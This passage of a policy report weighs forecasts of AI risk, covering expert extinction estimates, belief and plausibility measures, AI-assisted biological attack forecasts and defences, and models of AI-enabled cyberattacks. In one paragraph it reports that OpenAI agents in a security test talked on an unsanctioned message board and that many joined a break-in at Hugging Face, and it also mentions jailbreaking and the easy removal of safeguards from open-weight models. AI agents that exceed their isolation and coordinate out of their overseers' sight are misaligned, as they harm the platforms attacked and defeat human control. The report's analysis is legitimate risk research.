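Experts in the study thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI deprived many people of money, votes or movement than if it did not. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since such a shock might lead governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event, and that concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration expected less risk after two incidents in which AI killed increasing numbers of people. Their median did fall, to 17%, in the hour-long version of the question, but it rose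 to 37% in the ten-minute version. An estimate that changes direction like this is a weak basis for planning a response to an accident.

McCaslin and colleagues see finding informative questions as only the first stage of a useful forecasting project. In later stages, forecasters would estimate how much particular policies reduce the risk and what they cost, and policymakers would say whether the results helped them.

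### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes do not resolve until 2030, but AI progress has already answered some of them. The clearest example is whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, as it has now settled several famous conjectures. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. It was not a strong crux, because the sceptics expected to put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not, and the concerned group expected to be slightly less worried if it happened.

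The METR question is harder to settle. In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. This makes a positive answer seem more likely than it did in 2023, but the question requires evaluators to conclude that AI has all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI that rented computers from several cloud providers would count as evading shutdown, or whether it would need to break into secure computing centres. If Blake and Yael react as they said they would, anyone who now puts the chance of a positive answer above 32% should expect the answer to widen the gap between them.

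The concerned group's top crux seems to be moving in the opposite direction. Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers named in it, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. A takeover is not the same as extinction, but he doesn't sound as if he has halved his estimate.

The participants' published forecasts date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show whether the participants have updated since. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their views as they predicted they would.

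Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

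The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd estimates that the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

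In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. These dates could be right even though earlier forecasts were too slow, because excelling in every occupation is much harder than passing a test. But a plan that depends on having more than 20 years should specify what evidence would show that AI will reach this milestone much sooner.

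Some sceptics' views depend heavily on how long AI would take to become dangerous. One said that their view would be substantially different for later centuries, because advanced AI would take time to arrive, become misaligned and kill everyone. If the sceptics saw evidence that all this could happen much sooner, they should move some of the risk they spread over a thousand years into this century. The same evidence might hardly affect a concerned participant who already expected AI to become the main force shaping the future by 2045.

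### Should extinction probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of AI extinction risk at all. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but nothing similar enough to AI extinction has happened. The second is to use a theory, as scientists do when they combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a huge one, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and governance. The third is personal judgement, but the resulting estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

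Forecasters' track records can't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events and are graded with a common logarithmic score, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. If they forecast the same events, it would take about 100,000, including about 1,000 for events with a true chance below 1%. Even that is far more than anyone could collect for events resembling human extinction.

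Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on democratic grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't one. If officials multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by billions of deaths, they could use a poorly supported number to justify extreme measures, such as halting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

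The criticism of the estimates is strong, but governments still have to choose which policies to adopt. Some policies are worth adopting only if the risk is substantial, and a government that rejects them is acting as if the risk were below the level that would justify them. One reader replied that the risk could also turn out to be high, so policies should be helpful in that case too.

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a record on them. They also say that anyone who uses the extinction estimates should prefer those of forecasting specialists to those of AI experts. In Todd's scoring, AI experts predicted the recent pace of AI progress better than superforecasters did, which makes that advice less convincing. Specialists who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated dangers that depend on it, though being right about pace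 doesn't make someone right about extinction.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests another response, which is to report how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence directly supports a 1/6 chance of rolling a star, but the chance would be 4/6 if all three hidden sides had stars. Lohn calls the lower figure belief and the higher one plausibility.

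Experts can express this as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N their certainty that it won't, and I their ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Then:

belief = C, plausibility = 1 − N, probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts who both report a 25% chance of catastrophe could have very different triplets.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
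| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with no ignorance tells a policymaker that the evidence is complete and the risk is like a one-in-four gamble. More research won't improve that estimate, so the policymaker should decide whether protection is worth its price. An expert with 99.6% ignorance has almost no evidence either way. In that case, the policymaker might do better to fund research or take an inexpensive precaution that keeps options open.

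Lohn also shows that the two groups in the adversarial collaboration could have held the same belief in catastrophe even though their starting estimates were 250 times apart. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gets a probability of 0.1%, and a concerned participant with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gets 25%. They would disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn thinks it more likely that their beliefs did differ, given the arguments they made.

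The choice of measure can completely reorder a list of risks. In this invented example, each catastrophe would be equally bad.

| Pathway | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | [0.30, 0.60, 0.10] | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| Biological attack | [0.10, 0.10, 0.80] | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Loss of control | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Cyberattack ranks first by belief, loss of control by plausibility, and biological attack by probability. Ranking by belief favours dangers with a long record and would leave a new one near the bottom until evidence of harm accumulated. Ranking by plausibility has the opposite fault, because any danger nobody has studied scores near 100%. Neither measure accounts for tractability.

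The probability formula also has a problem, because it ignores I. An expert with [0.001, 0, 0.999] has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against, yet the formula gives a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 50%. It would also give about 50% for an expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], who would then no longer agree with the expert who has no ignorance.

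Combining experts' estimates also requires choosing a rule for doing so. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. A funder should therefore check whether its ranking changes under a different rule.

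Lohn acknowledges that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice estimating them than estimating probabilities. These estimates don't supply the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. But asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe makes them explain part of their answer. Lohn reports that Rosenberg and Karger (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, also recommend giving more weight to such alternatives.

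The measures are most useful alongside a switching value. Suppose a policy is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. For the expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0], belief and plausibility are both well above 5%, so the policy is worth adopting now. For the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], belief is below 5% and plausibility is above it, so learning more could change the decision.

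## AI-assisted biological attack: from forecasts to choices of defence

Biological attack is a better test than human extinction of whether forecasts can guide spending, because forecasters can ask about smaller and nearer events and governments already know the main defences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, reached certain abilities by early 2026.

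| Assumption | Experts' median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The fall to 0.4% is from 1.25%, not 1.5%, because the experts assessed the safeguards under the influenza scenario. The safeguards would require developers of the most advanced models to keep them closed, so that nobody else could download them, and to protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). In all major economies, companies that make DNA and RNA to order would have to check their customers and orders.

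On these medians, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points, or 89% of the increase. These forecasts are much closer to what a funder needs than a single probability of doom, because they include an assumption, an estimate of what happens if it fails, and a response.

### Two tests that pointed in opposite directions

Most participants did not expect AI to match the best of five virology teams on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute found, in a study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The institute thought AI had probably also passed a second threshold, on long written answers about biological threats.

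A planner who applied the survey's answers directly would then have multiplied the yearly risk by five. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who did not make this increase. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. These were different people, so the result doesn't necessarily show that anyone failed to update as they had said they would. But it suggests that a conditional forecast from one panel is a poor substitute for a new survey once the condition has come true.

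The second survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The table compares how many participants completed all three core tasks with how many the forecasters expected.

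| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would progress on the written test, but they overestimated how quickly it would progress in the laboratory. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the original disagreement, in which a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. Their answers were closer together the second time.

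The trial justifies at most a modest change to forecasts. With 153 participants, the percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out that the LLMs doubled a novice's chances. The models tested are also more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

The two tests also concern different attackers. The trial measured whether AI could help a beginner complete practical work. The troubleshooting test is arguably more relevant to people who already have laboratory skills and get stuck, and the trial included no such people. The trial therefore gives governments some reassurance about novices but much less evidence about trained groups.

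### From the forecast to a budget

Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change forecasts of the outbreak risk. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the people with LLMs succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did (compared with 5% of those without LLMs), and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold rise in success raised the median forecast only about fourfold. This makes sense because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several, and the forecasts cover accidental releases as well as attacks.

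A trial like this closely matches the signpost in the invented assumption list at the start, where the funder would move its money from cyber defence to biology if the chance of a biological attack rose by a fifth. By these forecasts, a 25% success rate would more than double the risk of an outbreak and easily justify the move. The forecasters didn't expect a rate that high soon. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

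The survey's two thresholds, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion, imply a value of $10 million per death. At that value, each tenth of a percentage point of yearly risk is an expected loss of at least $1 billion a year. The safeguards in the influenza scenario, which cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, would be worth at least $8.5 billion a year worldwide. If the total risk is only 0.2% and the loss is the same minimum, no defence can be worth more than about $2 billion a year.

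If the safeguards cost $5 billion a year and always removed 68% of the risk, as they do in that scenario, they would be worth buying only if the risk was above about 0.74%. The choice would then depend heavily on which AI capability assumption was right. At $1 billion a year, the threshold would be about 0.15%, just below the later median of 0.2%. Even that margin is unreliable, because safeguards on AI models can remove only the danger that AI adds, so they remove much less than 68% of the risk if AI adds little. However, a real epidemic could be far worse than the minimum in the question, which would make every defence worth more.

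### GovAI's model of the lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, tries to set out explicitly how test results translate into risk. It uses a simple model based on historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. The model estimates how the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone-wolf terrorist would change if AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also produced significant results in a study of the operational side of an attack.

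This is more useful than a test score alone because readers can dispute each part. For example, the effect of a 10-percentage-point rise depends on the starting level. If a model multiplies the number of people who want to attack by the share who are able to, a rise from 1% to 11% makes the risk 11 times as high, but a rise from 30% to 40% increases it by only a third. Evidence like the 6.6% internet-only result in Active Site's trial could narrow down the starting level, though the trial's tasks fell short of making a whole influenza virus.

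Righetti's analysis and the forecasts are not fully independent. The full report acknowledges the Forecasting Research Institute's help in running a survey, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The model also covers only one kind of attacker. Enabling more undergraduates to make dangerous pathogens does not increase the threat from a state laboratory that can already make them.

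### RAND's ranking of mitigations

A funder also needs to know which defences are worth developing. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) collected proposals from earlier reports and matched them to the steps someone might take to create a biological threat with AI. The five-person team then judged how feasible each proposal was and how much it would achieve. It prioritized seven strategies, which contain 12 mitigations.

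| Strategy | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous knowledge from AI models (five mitigations) | AI models |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of biological design tools | Specialised AI tools |
| Paying people to report safety flaws | AI models and tools |
| AI agents that work on biosecurity | Defence generally |
| Enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment | Laboratory supplies |
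| Checking records of how a design was made before synthesising DNA | DNA suppliers |
| Better disease surveillance and tracing of an attack to its source | After release |

Feasibility and impact together are close to tractability, so this ranking is nearer to the benefit-of-spending column than the MIT survey is. But scoring mitigations one at a time leaves out how they work together. Suppose a filter on an AI tool and a check on DNA orders each stop half of all attempts. If their failures are independent, the two together stop 75%, so adding the check to the filter stops only another 25 percentage points. If the same people get past both, the check adds nothing. A defence with a lower score that catches different people could be the better second purchase.

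Safeguards also depend on who controls the model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The team found that these models had capabilities comparable to those of the most advanced models, and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. Researchers are working on safeguards that resist tampering, but Guerra is unsure whether this work will ever succeed.

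This undermines one of the assumptions behind the 0.4% forecast, which is that the most advanced models would stay closed. A government that strengthened the safeguards on closed models while equally capable open ones were available would not get the protection the experts had in mind. The forecast also depends on DNA screening, the other half of the package, which is not yet mandatory across the whole private market, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard.

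### Nine defences for several kinds of attacker

In August 2026, RAND published a broader strategy, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, with Guerra as lead author. The team considered different types of attacker rather than assuming one, compared their abilities at each stage before an attack, and asked where a defence could stop or discourage them. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra says AI could lower the barriers to getting a weapon, help people evade biosecurity controls, and design agents not found in nature.

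The strategy has nine mitigations. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools. These include safeguards for open models and managed access, which lets only approved people use the most sensitive systems. One expands screening of products and customers. Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The last three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and rapid response to an outbreak.

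Managed access is already in limited use. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic said in August that protein design and other research biology capabilities in its most capable model were not generally available. AI companies decide when such restrictions begin by setting their own thresholds for biological capability.

RAND's most useful conclusions for a planner are about attackers. Restricting materials and information might stop an individual with few resources. It might not stop states and well-funded groups, so governments need to persuade them that an attack would fail or that they would be caught. The table applies this reasoning to the main types of defence and adds the other assumptions each defence relies on.

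| Defence | Attackers it suits best | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on AI models and managed access | Lone novices and poorly funded groups | Equally capable open models are unavailable or hard to misuse |
| Screening of customers and DNA orders | Lone novices and poorly funded groups | Suppliers in other countries also screen, and can recognise dangerous orders |
| Monitoring and shared warning signs | Novices and organised groups | Attackers use services that someone can monitor |
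| Attribution | States and groups that fear punishment | Investigators can identify the source convincingly |
| Early warning and outbreak response | Any attacker | Tests and treatments work against the pathogen, or scientists can adapt them in time |

Only the last row depends little on who attacks. Attribution has the most effect on states and the least on somebody who doesn't care about surviving, which is nearly the reverse of screening. Monitoring falls between them, since an organised group leaves more traces than one person, but a state can use its own models and suppliers.

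Outbreak response can also deter an attacker who expects it to work, which is why RAND includes it as a deterrent. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds its strategy for American biosecurity around the same idea. But a vaccine that arrives quickly saves lives even if the attacker never considered it.

RAND's strategy can be only partly combined with the forecasts because it addresses much larger events. Guerra says these are at least ten times the size of the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths. That means at least 70 million deaths, 700 times the threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so a planner can't take the survey's 1.5% as the chance of the events RAND wants to prevent. Smaller epidemics might also need quite different defences, since ordinary hospitals could cope with some of them.

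### Is planning too fixed on a lone terrorist?

Much of the evidence so far concerns a person with little training who uses a chatbot to make a virus. This is partly because researchers can recruit novices for a laboratory trial, which they can't do with a state weapons programme. Planners may therefore focus on defences against novices and neglect those against states.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report on an expert roundtable, makes a related objection to a single policy. AI could increase both the number of people able to attack and the harm that skilled attackers can do. Restrictions on information respond to the first risk, but they may hardly affect people who already have the information.

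We can't tell from history alone which kind of attacker matters most. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that states have traditionally been a considerable source of biological risk, especially the Soviet Union, with its huge weapons programme. But it considers large attacks by states unlikely in the near term because biological weapons are so hard to control. Terrorists and apocalyptic groups have attempted attacks more often, with limited success because the work is difficult. If AI makes the work easier, the historical record will be a worse guide to the risk from terrorists than to the risk from states, which is a reasonable argument for paying attention to lone attackers.

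A funder may not need to resolve this completely. Suppose that a share n of the expected loss from attacks comes from lone novices, and the rest from states and well-funded groups. For the same price, access controls would remove 60% of the loss from novices and 5% of the rest, while better outbreak response would remove 25% of the loss from anyone. These figures are invented. Access controls are the better purchase if:

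0.6n + 0.05(1 − n) > 0.25

This is true when n, the novices' share, is above about 36%, so the funder only needs to know whether n is above or below that figure.

Outbreak response also works against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. Batalis argues in *Anticipating Biological Risk* that policymakers need a range of tools for biological threats from any source. Suppose natural epidemics and accidents cause as much expected loss as attacks, and that response removes a quarter of that loss too while access controls remove none of it. The switching value for n then rises from 36% to 82%. A defence planner who counts only attacks could therefore choose access controls, while a health planner with the same figures would choose outbreak response.

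Novices' share of the loss, n, also changes as the funder spends money. If n starts at 50%, access controls are the better first purchase. They would prevent most of the loss from novices but little of the rest, so n would fall to about 30%. A second round of access controls with the same proportional effects would then be worth less than outbreak response. This is a better argument for layers than the general point that any one defence can fail, because the funder can also use it to decide when to move to the next layer. Treating n as fixed would repeat the mistake of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, which treated attackers' choices as fixed.

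### Known viruses and designed ones

Outbreak response depends more on the pathogen than on the attacker. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering argues that AI can help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but can't invent new ones from nothing, and that people would still need essential supplies. On this view, the foundation of defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few additions specific to AI.

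Another article in War on the Rocks argues that this foundation may be outdated because adversaries can now design threats to evade surveillance built for natural pathogens and to defeat stockpiled treatments. Integrating biodefence with ordinary public health was right for natural threats but may not suit designed ones.

The disagreement matters more for some purchases than for others. A stockpile of one drug helps only if the attack uses a known pathogen that the drug treats. Protective equipment, general methods for detecting unfamiliar infections, and the capacity to develop a new vaccine quickly depend less on knowing the pathogen in advance. A funder who is unsure which article is right could therefore still buy outbreak response, but should put less into stockpiles for particular diseases.

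Screening has a similar weakness. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considered fixed lists of dangerous sequences insufficient if people could easily design new organisms. It judged that ability to be well beyond the best AI systems of the time, but possibly closer than it seemed. According to RAND, scientists showed in 2026 that AI models could design entirely new viruses. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the result isn't conclusive, but it makes it harder to defend a plan that assumes every threat will be on a list.

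### When to act

RAND warns that some of the nine mitigations would take years to build, and that waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave a gap. Guerra told Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. These positions are consistent if preparing a defence takes longer than the warning time before a threshold is crossed. Dewar and colleagues use the same condition as their test for acting before an assumption fails.

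Other measures can wait for a signpost, meaning an observable development linked to a response agreed in advance. *From capability uplift to capability governance* takes this approach, which the US National Academies recommended. For example, if AI agents can turn a broad biological goal into a full sequence of computer and laboratory work, evaluators should find out whether the agents only suggest steps or can also order materials and control instruments. The response would include records that nobody can secretly alter and human approval before an agent acts outside the computer.

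A company could introduce an approval rule fairly quickly, so a trigger suits it well. A disease surveillance network takes much longer to build, and several of RAND's mitigations are less effective if the United States acts alone, so negotiating with other countries would add further time. For these measures, the signpost would probably appear too late.

Acting early can also do harm if the danger turns out to be small. Restricting biological data could slow medical research, and RAND's strategy covers some of the tools and datasets that have helped recent advances. Guerra proposes tiers of access, so that approved scientists can still use the most sensitive data. Better disease surveillance does not restrict research, so it is easier to justify while the evidence is unclear.

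### Recommendations and actual spending

Surveillance and early warning appear in nearly every recent set of proposals. Dettman and colleagues gave surveillance priority, and RAND's nine mitigations include early warning. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) recommended both in *Infinite Potential*, after crisis exercises about AI-assisted viruses. All three come from RAND, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua also worked on both the ranking and the August strategy.

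The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a separate group that advises on US policy, reached a similar conclusion. In July 2026 it made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense, a plan for ending the threat of pandemics. The commission's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines. Most of this would be useful against any attacker. The accompanying paper, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), takes a stronger view of the threat than Active Site's trial supports, stating that LLMs can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. Few of the proposed investments depend on that being true for novices.

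A sixteenth priority doesn't help a budget office decide what to cut, and a package of nine mitigations doesn't help it choose if there is money for only three. Two workshops run by RAND and the nonprofit Helena made some progress towards costing the options. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, where 22 participants proposed mitigations and ways they could fail. At the second, in May, 15 specialists turned the proposals into plans that set out the resources each would need, how to measure its success and what other work it depended on.

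In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, and would move the money to other types of vaccine. Developers can redesign mRNA vaccines quickly for a new pathogen, so the decision reduced investment in one of the few defences that are useful almost regardless of the attacker or the pathogen. Whether it weakened biodefence overall depends on how quickly developers can adapt the replacement vaccines.

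CSIS also warned of proposed cuts to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for national security risks. The sums are small compared with the cost of vaccines or surveillance, but a plan that delays further spending until a model crosses a dangerous threshold depends on these agencies' staff to notice when that happens.

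## Numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The safety frameworks of AI companies tie safeguards to test results. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI object that a test can show when an AI model crosses a dangerous threshold, but not how much harm to expect or how much of it a defence would prevent. They propose estimating the harm itself, and started with cyberattacks because criminals already use AI for them and much of the damage can be expressed in dollars.

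### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The method has six steps. The first is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) started with categories that allowed 560 combinations. They dropped the implausible ones, kept common attacks that AI seemed likely to help, and built models of the nine that remained.

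| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing (deceptive messages) to divert a firm's payments |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data for extortion; selling access to firms' networks |
| A crime group of about ten with up to $1 million | Knocking websites offline; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| A leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a small power network; sabotage of a large one |
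| A top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker |

The second step breaks each scenario into four inputs:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The team calculates an attack's chance of success by multiplying probabilities, as Carlsmith does to estimate the chance of AI takeover. They divide the attack into up to 14 stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, and assume that every included stage must succeed.

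The third step estimates the loss without AI. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, criminals steal a firm's data, lock its files and demand payment. The team assumed ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million per success. This gives a total loss of $102 million a year. As a check, the team scaled up the ransom income to cover similar criminals everywhere and got about $600 million, not far from an outside estimate of $813 million for all ransoms paid in 2024. But this check doesn't cover the cost of recovery, which makes up about four-fifths of the loss in this model.

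The fourth step chooses indicators of AI ability, and the fifth asks experts how each input would change as AI improves. The team used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For each of several tasks, experts estimated each input assuming that task was the hardest an AI could reliably do. This is probably the weakest part of the method, because no data connect benchmark scores to what criminals achieve. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, for example, so the team used Cybench to estimate whether victims would pay, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles.

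In the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation estimates the total. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Each run uses only one expert's ranges, which avoids the takeover survey's problem of mixing different people's answers.

For inputs without a natural maximum, such as the number of attackers, the team used a curve whose average is:

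average = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

If the number of attackers is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 100, the average is about 32. The possibility of very high values can therefore raise the expected loss well above the figure an expert thinks most likely.

### Human and simulated experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked only on the small-firm ransomware scenario, which had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 sets of estimates. They did this twice, with a discussion in between.

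For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert then looked for implausible answers. The team also ran the simulated specialists on the ransomware scenario to compare them with people. The simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of attackers, attempts and losses were up to 70% lower. The increase in total loss that people expected from AI could be more than ten times what the simulated specialists expected.

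In the models, AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It had the largest proportional effect on phishing by amateurs. An AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised losses further.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large firms, where the estimated loss fell. The simulated specialists argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the specialists often gave narrower ranges than the no-AI model, which removed some of the rare high values and lowered the average. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

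No single input dominated across the nine models. An input that accounted for much of the change in one scenario could have little effect in another, and all four contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in the total. The number of attempts per attacker never accounted for the largest share of the change. The simulated specialists predicted that more attempts would increase the risk of detection and require more infrastructure. But their estimates for this kind of input were also lower than people's, so a human panel might have ranked it higher.

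Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but think the results can help to set priorities. This is safer than relying on the figures only if the errors are similar in every scenario. The narrow ranges distorted some scenarios more than others, so they could change the scenarios' ranking as well as the figures.

### Which input to study and which to defend

An input's effect on the total can differ from its effect on a decision. In the table's invented example, the best guesses give an expected loss of $20 million a year.

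| Input | Best guess | High value | Yearly loss if only this input is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 100 | $100 million |
| Attempts per attacker | 100 | 200 | $40 million |
| Chance of success | 2% | 6% | $60 million |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $1 million | $40 million |

The number of attackers affects the upper bound most because its high value is five times its best guess. If all four inputs took their high values, the loss would be $1.2 billion, though a simulation with independent inputs would rarely produce that combination.

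Suppose a government can pay for either faster patching (installing fixes for software flaws), which would halve the chance that an attack succeeds, or better backups, which would cut the loss from each successful attack by 40%. Patching would prevent half of the total loss and backups would prevent 40%, however many attackers there are. If the two cost the same, the government should choose patching. It doesn't need to study the number of attackers first, even though that number is the main reason the total loss is uncertain.

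The number of attackers could still determine whether patching is worth buying at all. If patching costs $15 million a year, it pays for itself only when there are more than 30 attackers, so a good estimate would be useful. It would be worth buying even with ten attackers if it cost $2 million a year, and the estimate would then have no value for this decision.

Now consider controls on access to AI models instead of backups. Suppose they cost the same as patching and would keep the number of attackers at 20 when it would otherwise rise to 100, but would have no effect if it would stay at 20 anyway.

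| Attackers without controls | Saving from patching | Saving from access controls |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10 million | $0 |
| 100 | $50 million | $80 million |

If the two cases are equally likely, access controls save $40 million on average and patching saves $30 million. A government that first learned which case it faced would choose patching in one and controls in the other, saving $45 million on average, so the information is worth up to $5 million a year. Here, the number of attackers affects the upper bound most. It is also the best input to study and, if it is going to rise, the best one to reduce.

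The chance of success has the second-largest effect on the upper bound, but learning it would not help to choose between the two programmes, because a higher chance increases the savings from both in the same proportion.

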